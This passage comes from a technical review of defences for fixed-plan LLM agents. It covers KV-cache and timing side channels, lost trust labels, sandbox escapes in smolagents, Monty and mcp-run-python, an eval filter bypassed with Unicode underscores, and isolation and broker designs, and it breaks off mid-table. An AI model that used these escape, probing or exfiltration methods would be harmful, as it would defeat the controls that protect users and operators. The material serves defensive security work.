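A model has to process the prompt before it can write anything. Services keep the intermediate results in a KV cache, so a later prompt with the same beginning can skip that part and its first token arrives sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that serving software looks up these results by the text alone, with no record of which customer sent it. If customers share the cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt, and a fast reply suggests that the guess is right.

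*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) describes a late-2024 audit that tested for prompt caching by sending the same prompts from one account, from accounts in the same organisation, and from accounts in different organisations. According to *From Models to Services*, the audit detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared the cache across users.

A match is easier to detect when it saves more work. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran a published attack that tried to pick the next token of a hidden prompt from 467 candidates. It succeeded 92.4% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, but only 6.2% of the time on one with 1.8 billion. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the speed difference also grows with the length of the matching text and disappears under heavy load, when queueing causes most of the delay.

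Load gives less protection if the attacker also times other requests. Serving software works in steps, each with a limit on how much text it processes. A cache match removes work from the queue, so everything behind it finishes earlier. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Their attacker surrounds a guess with tiny requests of its own and counts how many steps these take. They measured the attack by its advantage:

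```
advantage = P(answers "cached" | text is cached) − P(answers "cached" | text is not cached)
```

When traffic from a real service was replayed at up to half the server's capacity, a single guess had an advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The false-positive rate was therefore at most 2%. But the attacker needs the exact text and learns only whether somebody has sent it recently.

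Commercial providers now generally keep a separate cache for each organisation, workspace or account. This protects customers less when they use a relay, a company that forwards many customers' requests under its own account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) examined whether customers of OpenRouter, a large relay, share a cache. According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), Fahey found cache matches between different customers when requests went through OpenRouter's own accounts, but none when each customer supplied a separate key from the provider.

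Sun and colleagues then tested 28 model labels on OpenRouter and found cache matches between accounts for 12 of them, which carried 33.7% of the volume. They didn't need to time anything, because the reply reports how many tokens came from the cache. In each test, one account sent a long random text, a second account sent the same text, the first repeated it, and the second sent an unrelated text. If the accounts share a cache, only the second and third requests should report a match. Because the text was random, another customer was extremely unlikely to have sent it already.

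The fix is partly outside a relay's control. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace and allows up to 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers can't give each one its own workspace.

None of these cache experiments attacked a fixed-plan agent, but agents are suitable targets because their prompts begin with long public instructions. Sun and colleagues collected 17 of these openings from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were over 1,024 tokens, long enough for services to cache. A planner's prompt would similarly put the user's request after the public text, so an attacker who shared the cache could append guesses at the request to that text. Acme would have an easier task because it knows the exact text of its invoice. If it could also reproduce the wording around the invoice, it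 could test whether anyone's quarantined model had recently read the invoice.

### Other programs on the same machine

Programs on one machine share the processor's caches, which hold recently used memory. A process can fill part of a cache with its own data, wait, and then time how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads suggest that another program has pushed the data out. In the invoice plan, `pay` and `forward` run different code, so this method could in principle show which branch the interpreter took.

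It is unclear how much a working agent would leak this way. Yan and Zhang exclude hardware side channels from their threat model, and Sun and Xiao's attacker sees only the replies to its own requests. The interpreter spends most of its time waiting for models and websites, so there is little computation to observe, though each burst may be easier to notice. Running the interpreter on a separate machine would remove this observer but not the other two.

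### Taking the clock out of the plan language

A plan that can read a clock can measure how long the quarantined model takes to answer a question about the confidential contract. If the interpreter labels clock readings as public, the difference between two readings is also public, and the plan can send it anywhere. Leaving clock functions out of the plan language prevents this, as long as no tool returns the time either. If a tool reports when it received a request, the plan can get the same measurement by calling it before and after querying the quarantined model.

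None of this affects an outsider, who has their own clock. The internet provider can timestamp every packet, and the exchange-rate site can timestamp both requests, as the attacker's server did in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

To hide the size and timing of a model's reply from the internet provider, the model service, or a proxy between it and the provider, has to pad or delay the reply before it reaches the part of the network being watched. The interpreter can't hide them by waiting before it passes the reply to the plan, because the provider has already seen the reply's size and arrival time. Waiting can hide only the time of the agent's next request.

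### Padding replies to one of four durations

Suppose the model service holds each complete reply until 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds after the request, whichever comes next. An observer can then distinguish only four durations, so by the same bound as for loop counts, duration reveals at most log₂(4) = 2 bits per reply. Each run of the invoice plan involves two model replies, one from the planner and one from the quarantined model, so their durations reveal at most 4 bits in total.

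The added delay depends on how long replies would otherwise take. Suppose half are ready within 2 seconds, a quarter take 2 to 4 seconds, an eighth take 4 to 8, and an eighth take 8 to 16. The table compares three choices.

| Permitted durations | Most bits per reply | Average bits per reply | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds | 2 | 1.75 | 5 seconds |
| 4 or 16 seconds | 1 | 0.81 | 7 seconds |
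| 16 seconds | 0 | 0 | 16 seconds |

Reducing the number of possible reply durations from four to two cuts the maximum leak from two bits to one and adds 2 seconds to the average reply. Using a single duration removes the last bit but adds another 9 seconds, because every reply then has to take as long as the slowest one.

The limit holds only if the service releases each reply in one piece, because streaming would reveal the timing of each token. The service also has to pad replies to a fixed size, or their size would reveal more. If a reply isn't ready after 16 seconds, the service has to return an error at that point, because a later reply would add a fifth possible duration.

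Random delays are a weaker alternative, because an attacker can average them out over repeated attempts or look for a difference larger than the noise. In Sun and Xiao's cache attack, 20 milliseconds of random noise left the attacker's advantage above 0.98. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, 9 to 16 times as long as the timing difference they were meant to hide.

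### Batching and separate caches

Batching tokens makes a chat less pleasant to read because the text arrives in chunks, but it hardly affects an agent with a fixed plan, since the interpreter can't use a number until the whole number has arrived. Turning off streaming for the quarantined model is therefore probably the least disruptive improvement. It hides the intervals between tokens and the length of each token, but not the total size or duration of the reply.

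Separate caches stop one customer from detecting another's prompts, but they also prevent customers from reusing each other's cached computation. In Yan and Zhang's tests, separate caches increased the typical wait for the first token by 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model. Their defence, Mirage, keeps the shared cache and slows replies only after too many different guesses follow the same prompt beginning. It reduced the success rate of three published attacks to 0.4% or less and increased the typical wait for ordinary public prompts by no more than 1.5%.

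Mirage probably wouldn't stop Sun and Xiao's attack. It delays the reply to the guess, but the processor moves on to the next request immediately, so the attacker's other requests still finish early. Sun and Xiao tested defences that only make a match look like a miss, and their attack still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. They also proved that if a defence allows an advantage of at most ε, a customer's benefit from text that k other accounts wrote is at most of order kε, so with no leakage, customers can't benefit from each other's text.

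This limit matters less for agents than it first appears, because most of the text they share is public. Sun and colleagues propose sharing the cache for the public instructions and caching everything after them separately for each customer. They replayed 5,713 requests this way and estimated that costs would rise by 1.7% to 2.5%. A match on the public part shows only that somebody uses the same agent, which is rarely a secret for a popular product.

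### Fixed schedules

An interpreter can also make its outgoing requests at fixed times. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a program that checks everything an agent sends. The program can add random delays, which reduce a timing leak, or release messages at regular intervals, which makes the gaps between them independent of what the agent is doing. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the program.

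Under the padding scheme, 16-second slots would be long enough for any model reply in the invoice plan. After planning, the payment path has four calls and the forwarding path has five, so every run would need five slots and take 80 seconds, even though the agent might otherwise finish in 10 or 20. That delay is tolerable for an overnight payment run, but not for someone waiting at a screen.

The payment path would also need harmless traffic in its unused slot, or the empty slot would reveal which branch the agent took. The schedule hides when the agent contacts a site, but not which site. Sending all the agent's traffic through one encrypted proxy would hide the sites from the internet provider, but the proxy's operator would see them.

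## Bugs in the trusted interpreter

Control-flow integrity (CFI) depends on the interpreter working as designed, because the trace of a run is whatever the interpreter does. Labels, policies and padded replies depend on it too. If a bug makes the interpreter do something the plan forbids, no other component in the design will stop it.

The worst bugs let an attacker run their own code inside the interpreter's process. That process usually holds the access keys for the tools, so the attacker's code can make payments directly, without a plan, a label or a policy check. The company Pydantic makes an interpreter called Monty, a sandbox meant to confine the code it runs. Another company, Prefect, runs Monty inside the same process as its agent software, so it helped to fund a public contest to break Monty. Prefect wrote in Pydantic's announcement of the contest that "a sandbox escape is a host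 compromise" when Monty is embedded this way.

Other bugs break only part of the guarantee:

| Kind of bug | What fails | What can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter loses a label | policies that depend on that value's label | CFI, and policies on other values |
| A policy check is wrong or never runs | the policy on that tool or argument | CFI, since the call is still one in the plan |
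| Code escapes from the restricted language into its host | CFI, labels and policies | limits outside the process, such as the bank's own payment ceiling |
| Something corrupts the interpreter's memory | at worst, everything an escape breaks; at best, only the current run | the same outside limits |

### A label lost before the payment check

For each operation in a plan, the interpreter sets aside the inputs' labels, computes the result with ordinary code and attaches the join of those labels to it. It has to do this for every operation in the plan language, including sorting, slicing, text formatting, dictionary lookups and composing error messages.

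Suppose a fraudster posing as a new supplier sends the firm an invoice for £430. The firm has no saved payee for this supplier, so the plan takes the account number from the invoice and removes any spaces:

```
3  raw     = ask_quarantined("Account number?", email, type=text)
4  account = raw.replace(" ", "")
```

Since `raw` is untrusted, `account` should be untrusted too, and the policy on `pay` should make the interpreter ask the user. But suppose `replace` has a bug. If there are no spaces to remove, it returns the original value with its label. Otherwise it creates new text and labels it as trusted, like text written in the plan itself.

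| Account number in the invoice | What `replace` returns | Label on `account` | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20445566 | the original value | untrusted | asks the user |
| 2044 5566 | new text | trusted, by mistake | pays £430 |

A developer who tests only with the first number will see the correct prompt, but the fraudster can trigger the bug just by typing a space. The run still follows the payment path, so CFI holds, but the money goes to the wrong account. If the euro plan formatted its total as text, the same kind of mistake could also let anyone read a figure meant for staff.

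Few cases of this kind are documented, probably because few products track labels. Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, does track them. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES had become part of the toolkit. The feature is still experimental, and Microsoft's guide describes settings that can give a value the wrong label even if the code has no bugs.

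One setting lets a developer declare how trustworthy a tool's output is, which overrides the normal rule of combining the input labels. If the firm declares its own currency converter trusted, the converted total is labeled trusted even when the original total was untrusted. Microsoft recommends the setting only for tools that bring in new data, not for tools that transform data the agent already has.

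Another setting determines how FIDES labels a tool's output when the developer forgot to label it. The default is untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, because "public" is the least restrictive label. If a developer forgets to label the output of a tool that reads the payroll, the confidentiality limit on a tool that posts to a public page won't stop that second tool from posting salaries, though a separate integrity check might.

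Labels can also disappear when software saves and restores a conversation. In Agent Framework, an individual content item without a label counts as trusted and public. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's notes, lists a fix from November 2026 that makes FIDES classify restored messages conservatively if they have no label. This suggests that an untrusted email could previously have lost its label in storage and come back as trusted. The notes give no details of the earlier behaviour and mention no attack.

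### Checks that are wrong or never run

A correct label gives no protection if nothing checks it, and Microsoft documents one such case. In a design called CodeAct, a model writes a short program that calls several tools, instead of requesting one call at a time. Microsoft's package *agent-framework-monty* (2026) runs these programs in Monty. FIDES works in a layer between the agent and its tools. Calls from inside a program bypass that layer, so FIDES checks the request to run the program but not the calls the program makes.

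If a developer gives `pay` to Monty as one of its tools, the policy on `pay` never runs, even with FIDES switched on. The package logs a warning when it detects FIDES settings on such a tool, but it doesn't block the tool. Microsoft cautions that the setup may be unsafe even when no warning appears, and advises developers to keep tools that need FIDES out of the generated programs.

A CaMeL-style plan is this kind of program. A developer who combined Monty with FIDES to build a similar agent would have an interpreter and a label tracker, but no labels or policy checks inside the plan.

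Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had a similar failure with a different kind of label. Organisations can mark emails as confidential to keep Copilot from processing them. According to TechInformed, Microsoft blamed "a code issue" for Copilot picking up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite these labels. Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, reports that customers noticed the problem on 21 January and that Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February. By 20 February the fix had reached most of the affected organisations. Copilot doesn't follow a fixed plan, so this isn't a failure of CFI, but it shows how a check can miss particular cases even without an attacker.

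Sometimes the check runs but the rule is too loose. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026) describes a bug of this kind in mcp-run-python, a tool that runs Python code for language models and is connected with Pydantic's agent library. The tool was supposed to isolate the code from the network, but its permissions allowed access to the host computer's internal address. The code could therefore send requests to services meant to be reachable only from that computer.

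The interpreter also has to check that a user's approval of, say, a £430 payment is used only for that payment. The Agent Framework release of 13 November tied each approval to the exact stored call. The previous release made FIDES replace a placeholder with the hidden value only after the policy has approved the call, and refuse a call if the tool's policy is invalid. It's unclear from Releasebot's copy of the release notes whether anyone could have exploited the earlier versions.

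### Escapes from the restricted language

CaMeL's plans use a restricted version of Python, and the interpreter has to block their access to the rest of the language, which can open files and start other programs. This is difficult if the interpreter is itself a Python program, because a value in the plan may be a real Python object. Every Python object has built-in attributes that lead to its class, and from there to other classes in the same process. The interpreter therefore has to block every indirect route to the commands that open files or start programs, as well as the commands themselves.

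smolagents, a library from Hugging Face, shows how hard this is. Its agents write Python code, which a local executor runs under restrictions. Researchers found two ways out of the executor in 2025.

| Vulnerability | What the executor missed | Fixed in | Published severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | permitted modules and functions that gave access to forbidden ones | 1.17.0 | 9.9 |
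| CVE-2025-9959 | some of the special attributes that expose an object's internals | 1.21.0 | 7.6 |

Two public records of CVE-2025-5120 differ on its severity score and on which versions were vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, has no score from NVD itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), from a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, has a critical score of 9.9. That score assumes a low impact on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that lets an attacker run any code on the host. NVD's description lists only version 1.14.0 as vulnerable, while OSV lists every version before 1.17.0. It is safer for users of older versions to rely on OSV's list.

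JFrog, the security company that found CVE-2025-9959, gives it a lower score of 7.6 in *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025), although the consequence is much the same. JFrog notes that an attacker would first need a prompt injection to get the agent to write malicious code. The 9.9 score is based on an easy attack that needs no action from a user, so the gap may come partly from how each scorer treated the prompt injection.

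CVE-2025-9959 affected every version before 1.21.0, including those already patched for CVE-2025-5120. JFrog advises developers not to use the local executor at all and suggests one that runs the code in WebAssembly, a separate and more confined environment.

mcp-run-python had an escape too, apart from its loose network rule. It ran Python inside Pyodide, a version of Python that itself runs inside JavaScript. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026), the tool left open a bridge between the two languages. Any Python code could cross the bridge, change the JavaScript environment around it and take over the server.

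CaMeL's interpreter is also a Python program, so its developers have to avoid the same kind of mistake. The smolagents cases are not evidence that they made such a mistake.

### Memory corruption in Monty

For Monty, Pydantic instead wrote a new Python interpreter in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, and gave Python programs access only to the functions that a developer provides. This removes most of the routes that smolagents had to block one by one. But because Monty is a new interpreter, it has to manage Python's objects in memory itself. A small part of the code that does this is marked `unsafe`, which means the programmer has to guarantee memory safety because the compiler can't.

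In April 2026, Pydantic put Monty on a public server and offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out of it and read a secret. According to Pydantic, the secret was extracted in less than 48 hours, and Owen Kwan of Veria Labs won the prize.

The attack combined two bugs. Monty's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, did not track every object still in use, so Monty could free a list while still sorting it. A specially written program could then put other data in the list's place, and the `unsafe` code, which relied on an object never changing type, would treat that data as the original list. This use-after-free error can let an attacker run arbitrary code.

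Neither bug alone would probably have been enough. Pydantic argues that without the `unsafe` code, the garbage collector's mistake would only have crashed Monty or produced wrong results. Pydantic had written down the assumptions behind the `unsafe` code and tested it with Miri, a tool that finds memory errors in Rust, but those assumptions didn't allow for a faulty garbage collector. Pydantic added the missing objects to the list in version 0.0.16, but acknowledged that the collector's design still didn't rule out other omissions.

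A second, smaller fault was in the contest's virtual file system, part of the software around Monty. Stanislav Fort of AISLE received $300 for finding it. The same fault seems to have let somebody write to a fake secret file, which other participants read, thinking they had won. In an update from Pydantic, the engineer responsible said he had misused a badly designed interface that he had written himself. In an agent, a fault like this could leak data from one user's run into another's.

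### Two more rounds

Pydantic ran the contest twice more:

| Round | Dates in 2026 | Top prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April | $5,000 | secret taken in under 48 hours |
| 2 | from the end of May | $10,000 | no escape, no prize |
| 3 | August | $20,000 | none announced on Pydantic's later product page |

Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that participants in the second round found crashes and gaps in the resource limits, but nothing that crossed the sandbox's boundary. The repairs after round one may well have made Monty harder to break. But the post doesn't report how many people took part, so we can't tell how much of the difference between rounds came from less effort by attackers.

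For the third round, Pydantic ran each participant's code in a separate process on a remote server. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, there was still no second sandbox around Monty, so the round did test the interpreter. Each session was limited to 10 MiB of memory and five seconds of execution time. An attack that needed more memory or time would have failed, but it might work against a developer who sets looser limits.

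No result for round three seems to be public. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, a product page that cites the contest as evidence of testing, says only that the final round ran through August. Pydantic had planned to release version 1 of Monty after the round, and Microsoft's package was using Monty 1.0 or later by November. The release doesn't show whether anyone escaped, because Pydantic could have fixed the bug first.

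Nearly all of this evidence comes from Pydantic itself. The company counted about 1.5 million requests from roughly 650 internet addresses in round one, and cites the small number of bugs found as a sign of good design. But many of those requests may have been variations on the same idea, and Pydantic concedes that they didn't cover every way to attack Monty. Just before round two, Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, had the coding agent Claude Code examine the latest release. It found that unsupported features generally failed with a clear error instead of escaping into the host. This outside check is useful, but an AI-assisted review of how Monty behaves is much less thorough than a security audit.

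### Attackers who supply code and attackers who supply data

In both the smolagents and the Monty cases, the attacker's own code ran in the interpreter. An outsider who attacks a fixed-plan agent supplies only data. Let B be the set of all pairs of a plan P and untrusted content u that trigger a serious bug. Then:

```
attacker supplies code:  needs any pair (P, u) in B
attacker supplies data:  needs a u such that (P, u) is in B,
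                         where P is a plan that an honest planner wrote
```

An escape in the contest doesn't show that an outsider could do the same to a fixed-plan agent. The contest participants supplied the code, so they could try any program the language permits, while a fraudster who sends an invoice has to find a bug that one of the firm's ordinary plans already reaches. The result matters more if a hostile user can get the planner to write the program they want, or if an attacker's text reaches the planner.

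The attack that JFrog describes also depends on smolagents letting the model write more code after it reads a web page or an email. An injection in that content can influence the new code. If the plan is set before the model reads any of this content, the attack should fail even if the interpreter contains the same bug. An agent that runs generated code in the ordinary loop doesn't have this protection, whichever interpreter it uses.

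Monty's sorting bug is a less clear case. An honest plan might well sort a list of invoices, and an outsider can influence their number and contents, which might have been enough to cause a crash. Running arbitrary code would have been much harder, because the attack in the contest depended on a specially written function that Monty called during the sort.

Other bugs need no code from the attacker. A space in an account number is enough to trigger the lost label in the invoice plan, and an email in Sent Items was enough to trigger Copilot's missed check. A loose network rule could be just as easy to exploit. Suppose a plan downloads the PDF that an invoice links to. If the policy permits internal addresses, the sender can supply one, and the agent will make the request from inside the firm's network.

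Malformed files are probably the most likely way for data alone to corrupt memory. Software that reads PDFs and images is often written in C or C++, where memory errors are common. If that software runs inside the interpreter's process, a malformed attachment could give an attacker control without changing the plan. None of the cases above is an example, but other programs that open untrusted files have long had this problem.

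### When software runs data as code

An outsider can also supply code if some part of the system treats data as code. On line 2 of the original invoice plan, the quarantined model has to return a number. A safe interpreter would accept only digits and a decimal point. But an interpreter running the same plan might pass the text to Python's `eval` function, so that "400 + 30" also works. Because `eval` runs whatever expression it receives, the quarantined model could then return a program instead of a number.

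*CVE-2025-2180* (eastebry, 2025) describes the same mistake in a popular tool that scans the files companies use to set up their servers. The tool ran `eval` on text it received, after removing most of Python's built-in functions and rejecting any text with two underscores in a row, because names with double underscores lead to an object's internals. eastebry found two ways around this check. One used unusual Unicode characters that passed the check but that Python converts into underscores before running the code. The scanner isn't an agent, but an agent's calculator or spreadsheet tool could easily use `eval` the same way.

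Templates and saved objects carry a similar risk. LangSmith is a service for testing applications built on language models, and its Playground let users fill in prompt templates. 0xn3va's *Achieving remote code execution in LangSmith Playground using unsafe template formatting* describes using templates to read the server's environment variables, which often contain secrets. A second attack combined a template with a specially prepared saved object to run code on the server. The developers restricted what templates can access and added a list of the objects that the software may load. The attacker controlled both the template and the data, so an outsider who controlled only the data would have a harder time. The attack would be easier if a plan used text from an email as the template, instead of inserting it into a template the planner wrote.

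Recent fixes to Agent Framework address some similar bugs. The October release tightened the rules on which object types the software may rebuild when it restores a saved run. A later release stopped text in a memory search from being read as part of the search command. Releasebot's copy of the notes presents both as ordinary fixes and describes no attack. Such bugs are still worth looking for in a fixed-plan agent, since an email can reach saved state or a search without passing through the planner.

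### What outsiders have checked

No independent audit of CaMeL's or FIDES's code appears to be public. The formal models from Costa and colleagues and from Garby and colleagues are no substitute for an audit, because a proof about a model can show that the labelling rule is sound but not that a programmer applied it in `replace`.

Microsoft's version of FIDES has also changed since the paper. It now saves conversations, resumes them after an approval and works with several outside services, and most of the recent fixes concern these additions. Three Python releases between 30 October and 13 November 2026 fixed how FIDES handles restored history, placeholders, approvals and the settings of the quarantined model. So many fixes in two weeks could mean that the code was in poor shape, or that Microsoft had started to review it closely. Either way, developers who use FIDES for payments or confidential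 files have good reason to keep it up to date and to test their own tools' labels, including with badly formatted data.

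## Isolating, shrinking and verifying the interpreter

Updates fix only known bugs. To guard against the rest, developers can isolate the interpreter to limit what a bug can affect, shrink the plan language so that the interpreter is easier to implement correctly, or prove that the code is correct. Each approach still depends on something else being correct, such as a kernel, a compiler or the statement of the theorem being proved.

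Attackers do find such bugs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes how contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 broke into the coding agents Codex and Cursor. The rules required each attack to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page, a code repository or a media file, and to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. Neither agent follows a fixed plan, so the results don't directly apply to agents that do, but those agents open the same kinds of file.

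### Five kinds of isolation

A process has its own memory, so running the interpreter in a separate process, as Pydantic did for the third Monty contest, keeps a corrupted interpreter out of the agent software's memory. But the process can still make system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel, to open files, start programs and connect to the network. Stronger isolation restricts these calls or sends them to a different kernel.

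| Isolation | What it adds | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | its own memory | the host's kernel, for every system call |
| System-call filter | the kernel refuses calls that aren't on a list | the kernel code behind the permitted calls |
| Container | its own view of files, processes and network | the host's kernel and the software that sets up the container |
| User-space kernel | an ordinary process answers most system calls in place of the host's kernel | that process, and the host calls it makes |
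| Small virtual machine (microVM) | its own kernel on simulated hardware | the program that simulates the hardware, and the host's kernel beneath it |

Developers often combine these methods. Firecracker, which runs microVMs for Amazon's cloud services, puts its own process behind a filter that permits only 55 system calls. In *SideKernel*, a paper on a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than microVMs because a hostile program in a microVM must break out of the software that simulates the hardware before it can reach the host's kernel.

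### Five sandboxes compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products in May 2026, using default settings on the same Linux server. They assumed a company running untrusted code on its own machines, and they left out side channels and attacks between customers. To measure attack surface, they took 14 features that past attacks had used as starting points and counted how many were reachable from inside each sandbox. The vulnerability counts cover the 24 months to 20 May 2026.

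| Product and engine | Kind | Features reachable, of 14 | Published vulnerabilities | Of these, possible escapes | Engine version in the default installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, on Firecracker | microVM | 7 | 2 | 2 | unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox, on libkrun | microVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | updated every 1 to 3 months |
| Arrakis, on Cloud Hypervisor | microVM | 12 | 2 | 1 | unchanged for at least 471 days |
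| gVisor, on runsc | user-space kernel | 5 | 3 | 0 | current |
| Daytona, on runc | container | 11 | 4 | 4 | current |

Equal counts of reachable features don't mean equal risk. Daytona's container uses the host's kernel, so a bug behind any of its 11 features is a bug in the host. In a microVM, most requests to these features reach only the guest's kernel, and an attacker would still have to escape the virtual machine. The shared kernel matters because the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same period, compared with 11 for the five engines together.

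A narrow filter doesn't prevent bugs in the code that remains. Firecracker's two vulnerabilities were in its simulated hardware and in the program that launches it. The first let a guest write outside its proper memory, which is a plausible first step towards an escape, though nobody had published a complete attack using it.

libkrun's zero is hard to interpret. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of their ranking because they found no public fuzzing of libkrun (automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs) and no academic study of it. The lack of published bugs may only mean that few people have looked.

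Patch times depend more on the product than on the engine. Apart from one case in runc, the makers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor published each vulnerability and its fix on the same day. They coordinate publication with whoever reports the bug, so the matching dates don't measure how long the repair took. gVisor's makers released recent fixes between 165 and 458 days before publishing the vulnerabilities. Arrakis stayed on an old version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 newer releases, which included a fix for a possible escape. A company could therefore choose a strong kind of isolation and still run a version with a known vulnerability. Daytona receives fixes promptly, but it starts its containers with settings that switch off several of Linux's other protections.

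### A credential inside the virtual machine

Prasakis distinguishes between a sandbox's host boundary and its network boundary. The host boundary protects the computer's files and programs. The network boundary protects the data inside the sandbox and other people's systems. A microVM strengthens the host boundary but does little for the network boundary unless someone also restricts the microVM's network connections.

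Suppose the interpreter runs in a microVM and holds the access key for the firm's mail account. An attacker who takes over the interpreter can use the key to read the mailbox and send messages through the usual mail server, without escaping the microVM. A network filter that blocks every other address would still allow this, because the agent needs that server to forward invoices. The host's files remain intact, and the mail server receives requests from the right machine with a valid key.

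Isolation also doesn't prevent leaks that require no stolen key. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes an agent that is allowed to read a private file and to send text to a cloud model. Because both actions are allowed, a sandbox doesn't stop the agent from sending the file's contents to the model.

### Keeping credentials and final checks elsewhere

The firm could move its credentials into a second process, a broker, and give the interpreter no direct connection to the bank or the mail server. To pay Acme, the interpreter would send the broker a request. The broker would check the policy, add the credential and call the bank, then return only the result. An attacker who took over the interpreter could then send requests to the broker but would not get the credentials.

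How much this helps depends on what the broker accepts from the interpreter. If it accepts the interpreter's label for each value, a corrupted interpreter can mark a fraudster's account number as trusted. The broker should instead look up Acme's account in its own copy of the saved payees. It should also display any approval prompt itself, since a corrupted interpreter could show the user £430 and request £1,000.

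The broker would limit the damage because it has its own records, a £1,000 ceiling and a limit of one payment per run. An attacker who controlled the interpreter could overpay Acme by up to £570 on a £430 invoice, but could not pay a stranger without the user's approval. Without a broker, the attacker could use the key to spend as much as the bank allowed.

Confidentiality is harder because the broker can't see how a corrupted interpreter produced a message. To be safe, the broker has to treat every message as if it could contain everything the interpreter has read. Once the interpreter has opened the confidential contract, even a request for the dollar rate would count as possibly confidential. The firm could reduce this problem by starting a new interpreter for each task.

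Agent libOS comes close to this arrangement. In Zhang's design, the runtime checks authority at the point where an operation touches a file, an account or a network service, and generated code can't make that decision. This avoids the gap in Microsoft's Monty package, where calls from inside a program bypassed the layer containing FIDES. The runtime also keeps the labels and identifies the recipient. A human's approval to release sensitive data covers one exact message to one recipient and can be used only once.

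The runtime records each operation before it contacts the outside service. If it crashes after asking a bank to make a payment, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the request automatically. A simpler broker might pay the bill again after restarting.

Agent libOS moves trust to the runtime and whatever the runtime relies on. It also depends on nothing else being able to reach the same resources without going through the runtime. Zhang notes that an MCP server started as a local program runs with the rights of the host account, outside these controls. In Zhang's tests, the full runtime allowed no unauthorised effects and wrongly refused no actions, but Zhang designed both the system and the tests.

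Policies can be wrong too. Every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers of Rashidi's survey assumes an honest policy author, and none addresses mistakes in the policy. A broker whose ceiling was mistakenly set at £10,000 instead of £1,000 would enforce the £10,000 limit.

### Smaller plan languages

Shrinking the plan language removes features that plans rarely need but attackers can exploit. An obvious candidate is reflection, which lets a program look up classes and functions by name while it runs. The smolagents escapes relied on similar access to Python's internals. If the language has no syntax for reflection and its values aren't real Python objects, the interpreter has no such access to block.

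According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, CaMeL's version of Python leaves out user-defined and recursive functions. The winning attack on Monty needed a specially written function, so a plan in such a language couldn't carry it out even if the interpreter had the same garbage collector fault.

Loops can be limited as well. A general `while` loop may never end, but a loop over a list that the interpreter has already fetched runs once for each item. With n unpaid invoices, the euro plan makes at most n + 4 tool calls:

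```
unpaid_invoices: 1     exchange_rate: n + 1
book_call: at most 1   save_report:   1
```

For 15 invoices, the maximum is 19. A broker could enforce that limit, provided it obtained the invoice count itself. The limit offers little protection if an outsider can make the list very long, so the language or the policy also needs to cap the list's length.

Users must still trust the smaller language's interpreter, including its parser, its built-in operations and the label rule for each operation. Fewer operations mean fewer rules to test, but one wrong rule is still enough to lose a label. The language also does not fix bugs in the libraries that tools use to read PDFs or images. Planners lose convenient ways to write repeated steps, which matters for computer-use plans that already run to more than 200 lines.

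### Compilers that reject a plan before it runs

TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, leaves most of the programming language available and relies on the compiler to reject unsafe uses. Here a capability is a value that lets code do something, such as write to a file. It isn't a label, as in CaMeL. Scala's types can record which capabilities a function uses:

```
String -> String            uses no capabilities
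String ->{report} String    may use the file "report"
```

TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Code can work on the contents only through the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts functions of the first type and returns another wrapped value.

```
contract.map(text => text.length)                     accepted
contract.map(text => { report.write(text); text })    rejected
```

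The function on the second line uses `report`, so it has the wrong type and the compiler rejects the program before it can write anything. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents, but the cloud model receives only asterisks. A separate, trusted model can read the contents, and its answers stay wrapped too.

This works only if code can't hide what it uses. TACIT therefore compiles agents' programs in a "safe mode" that forbids reflection, unchecked type casts and calls to libraries not declared safe. File access lasts only for a marked block of code, and the compiler rejects attempts to carry it outside that block.

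The researchers tested TACIT with two models on a software project that contained secrets. They ran 120 combinations of ordinary tasks and injections, plus 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or tried to get them by deception.

| Model | Runs without a leak, TACIT | Runs without a leak, no wrapper | Ordinary tasks completed, TACIT | Ordinary tasks completed, no wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
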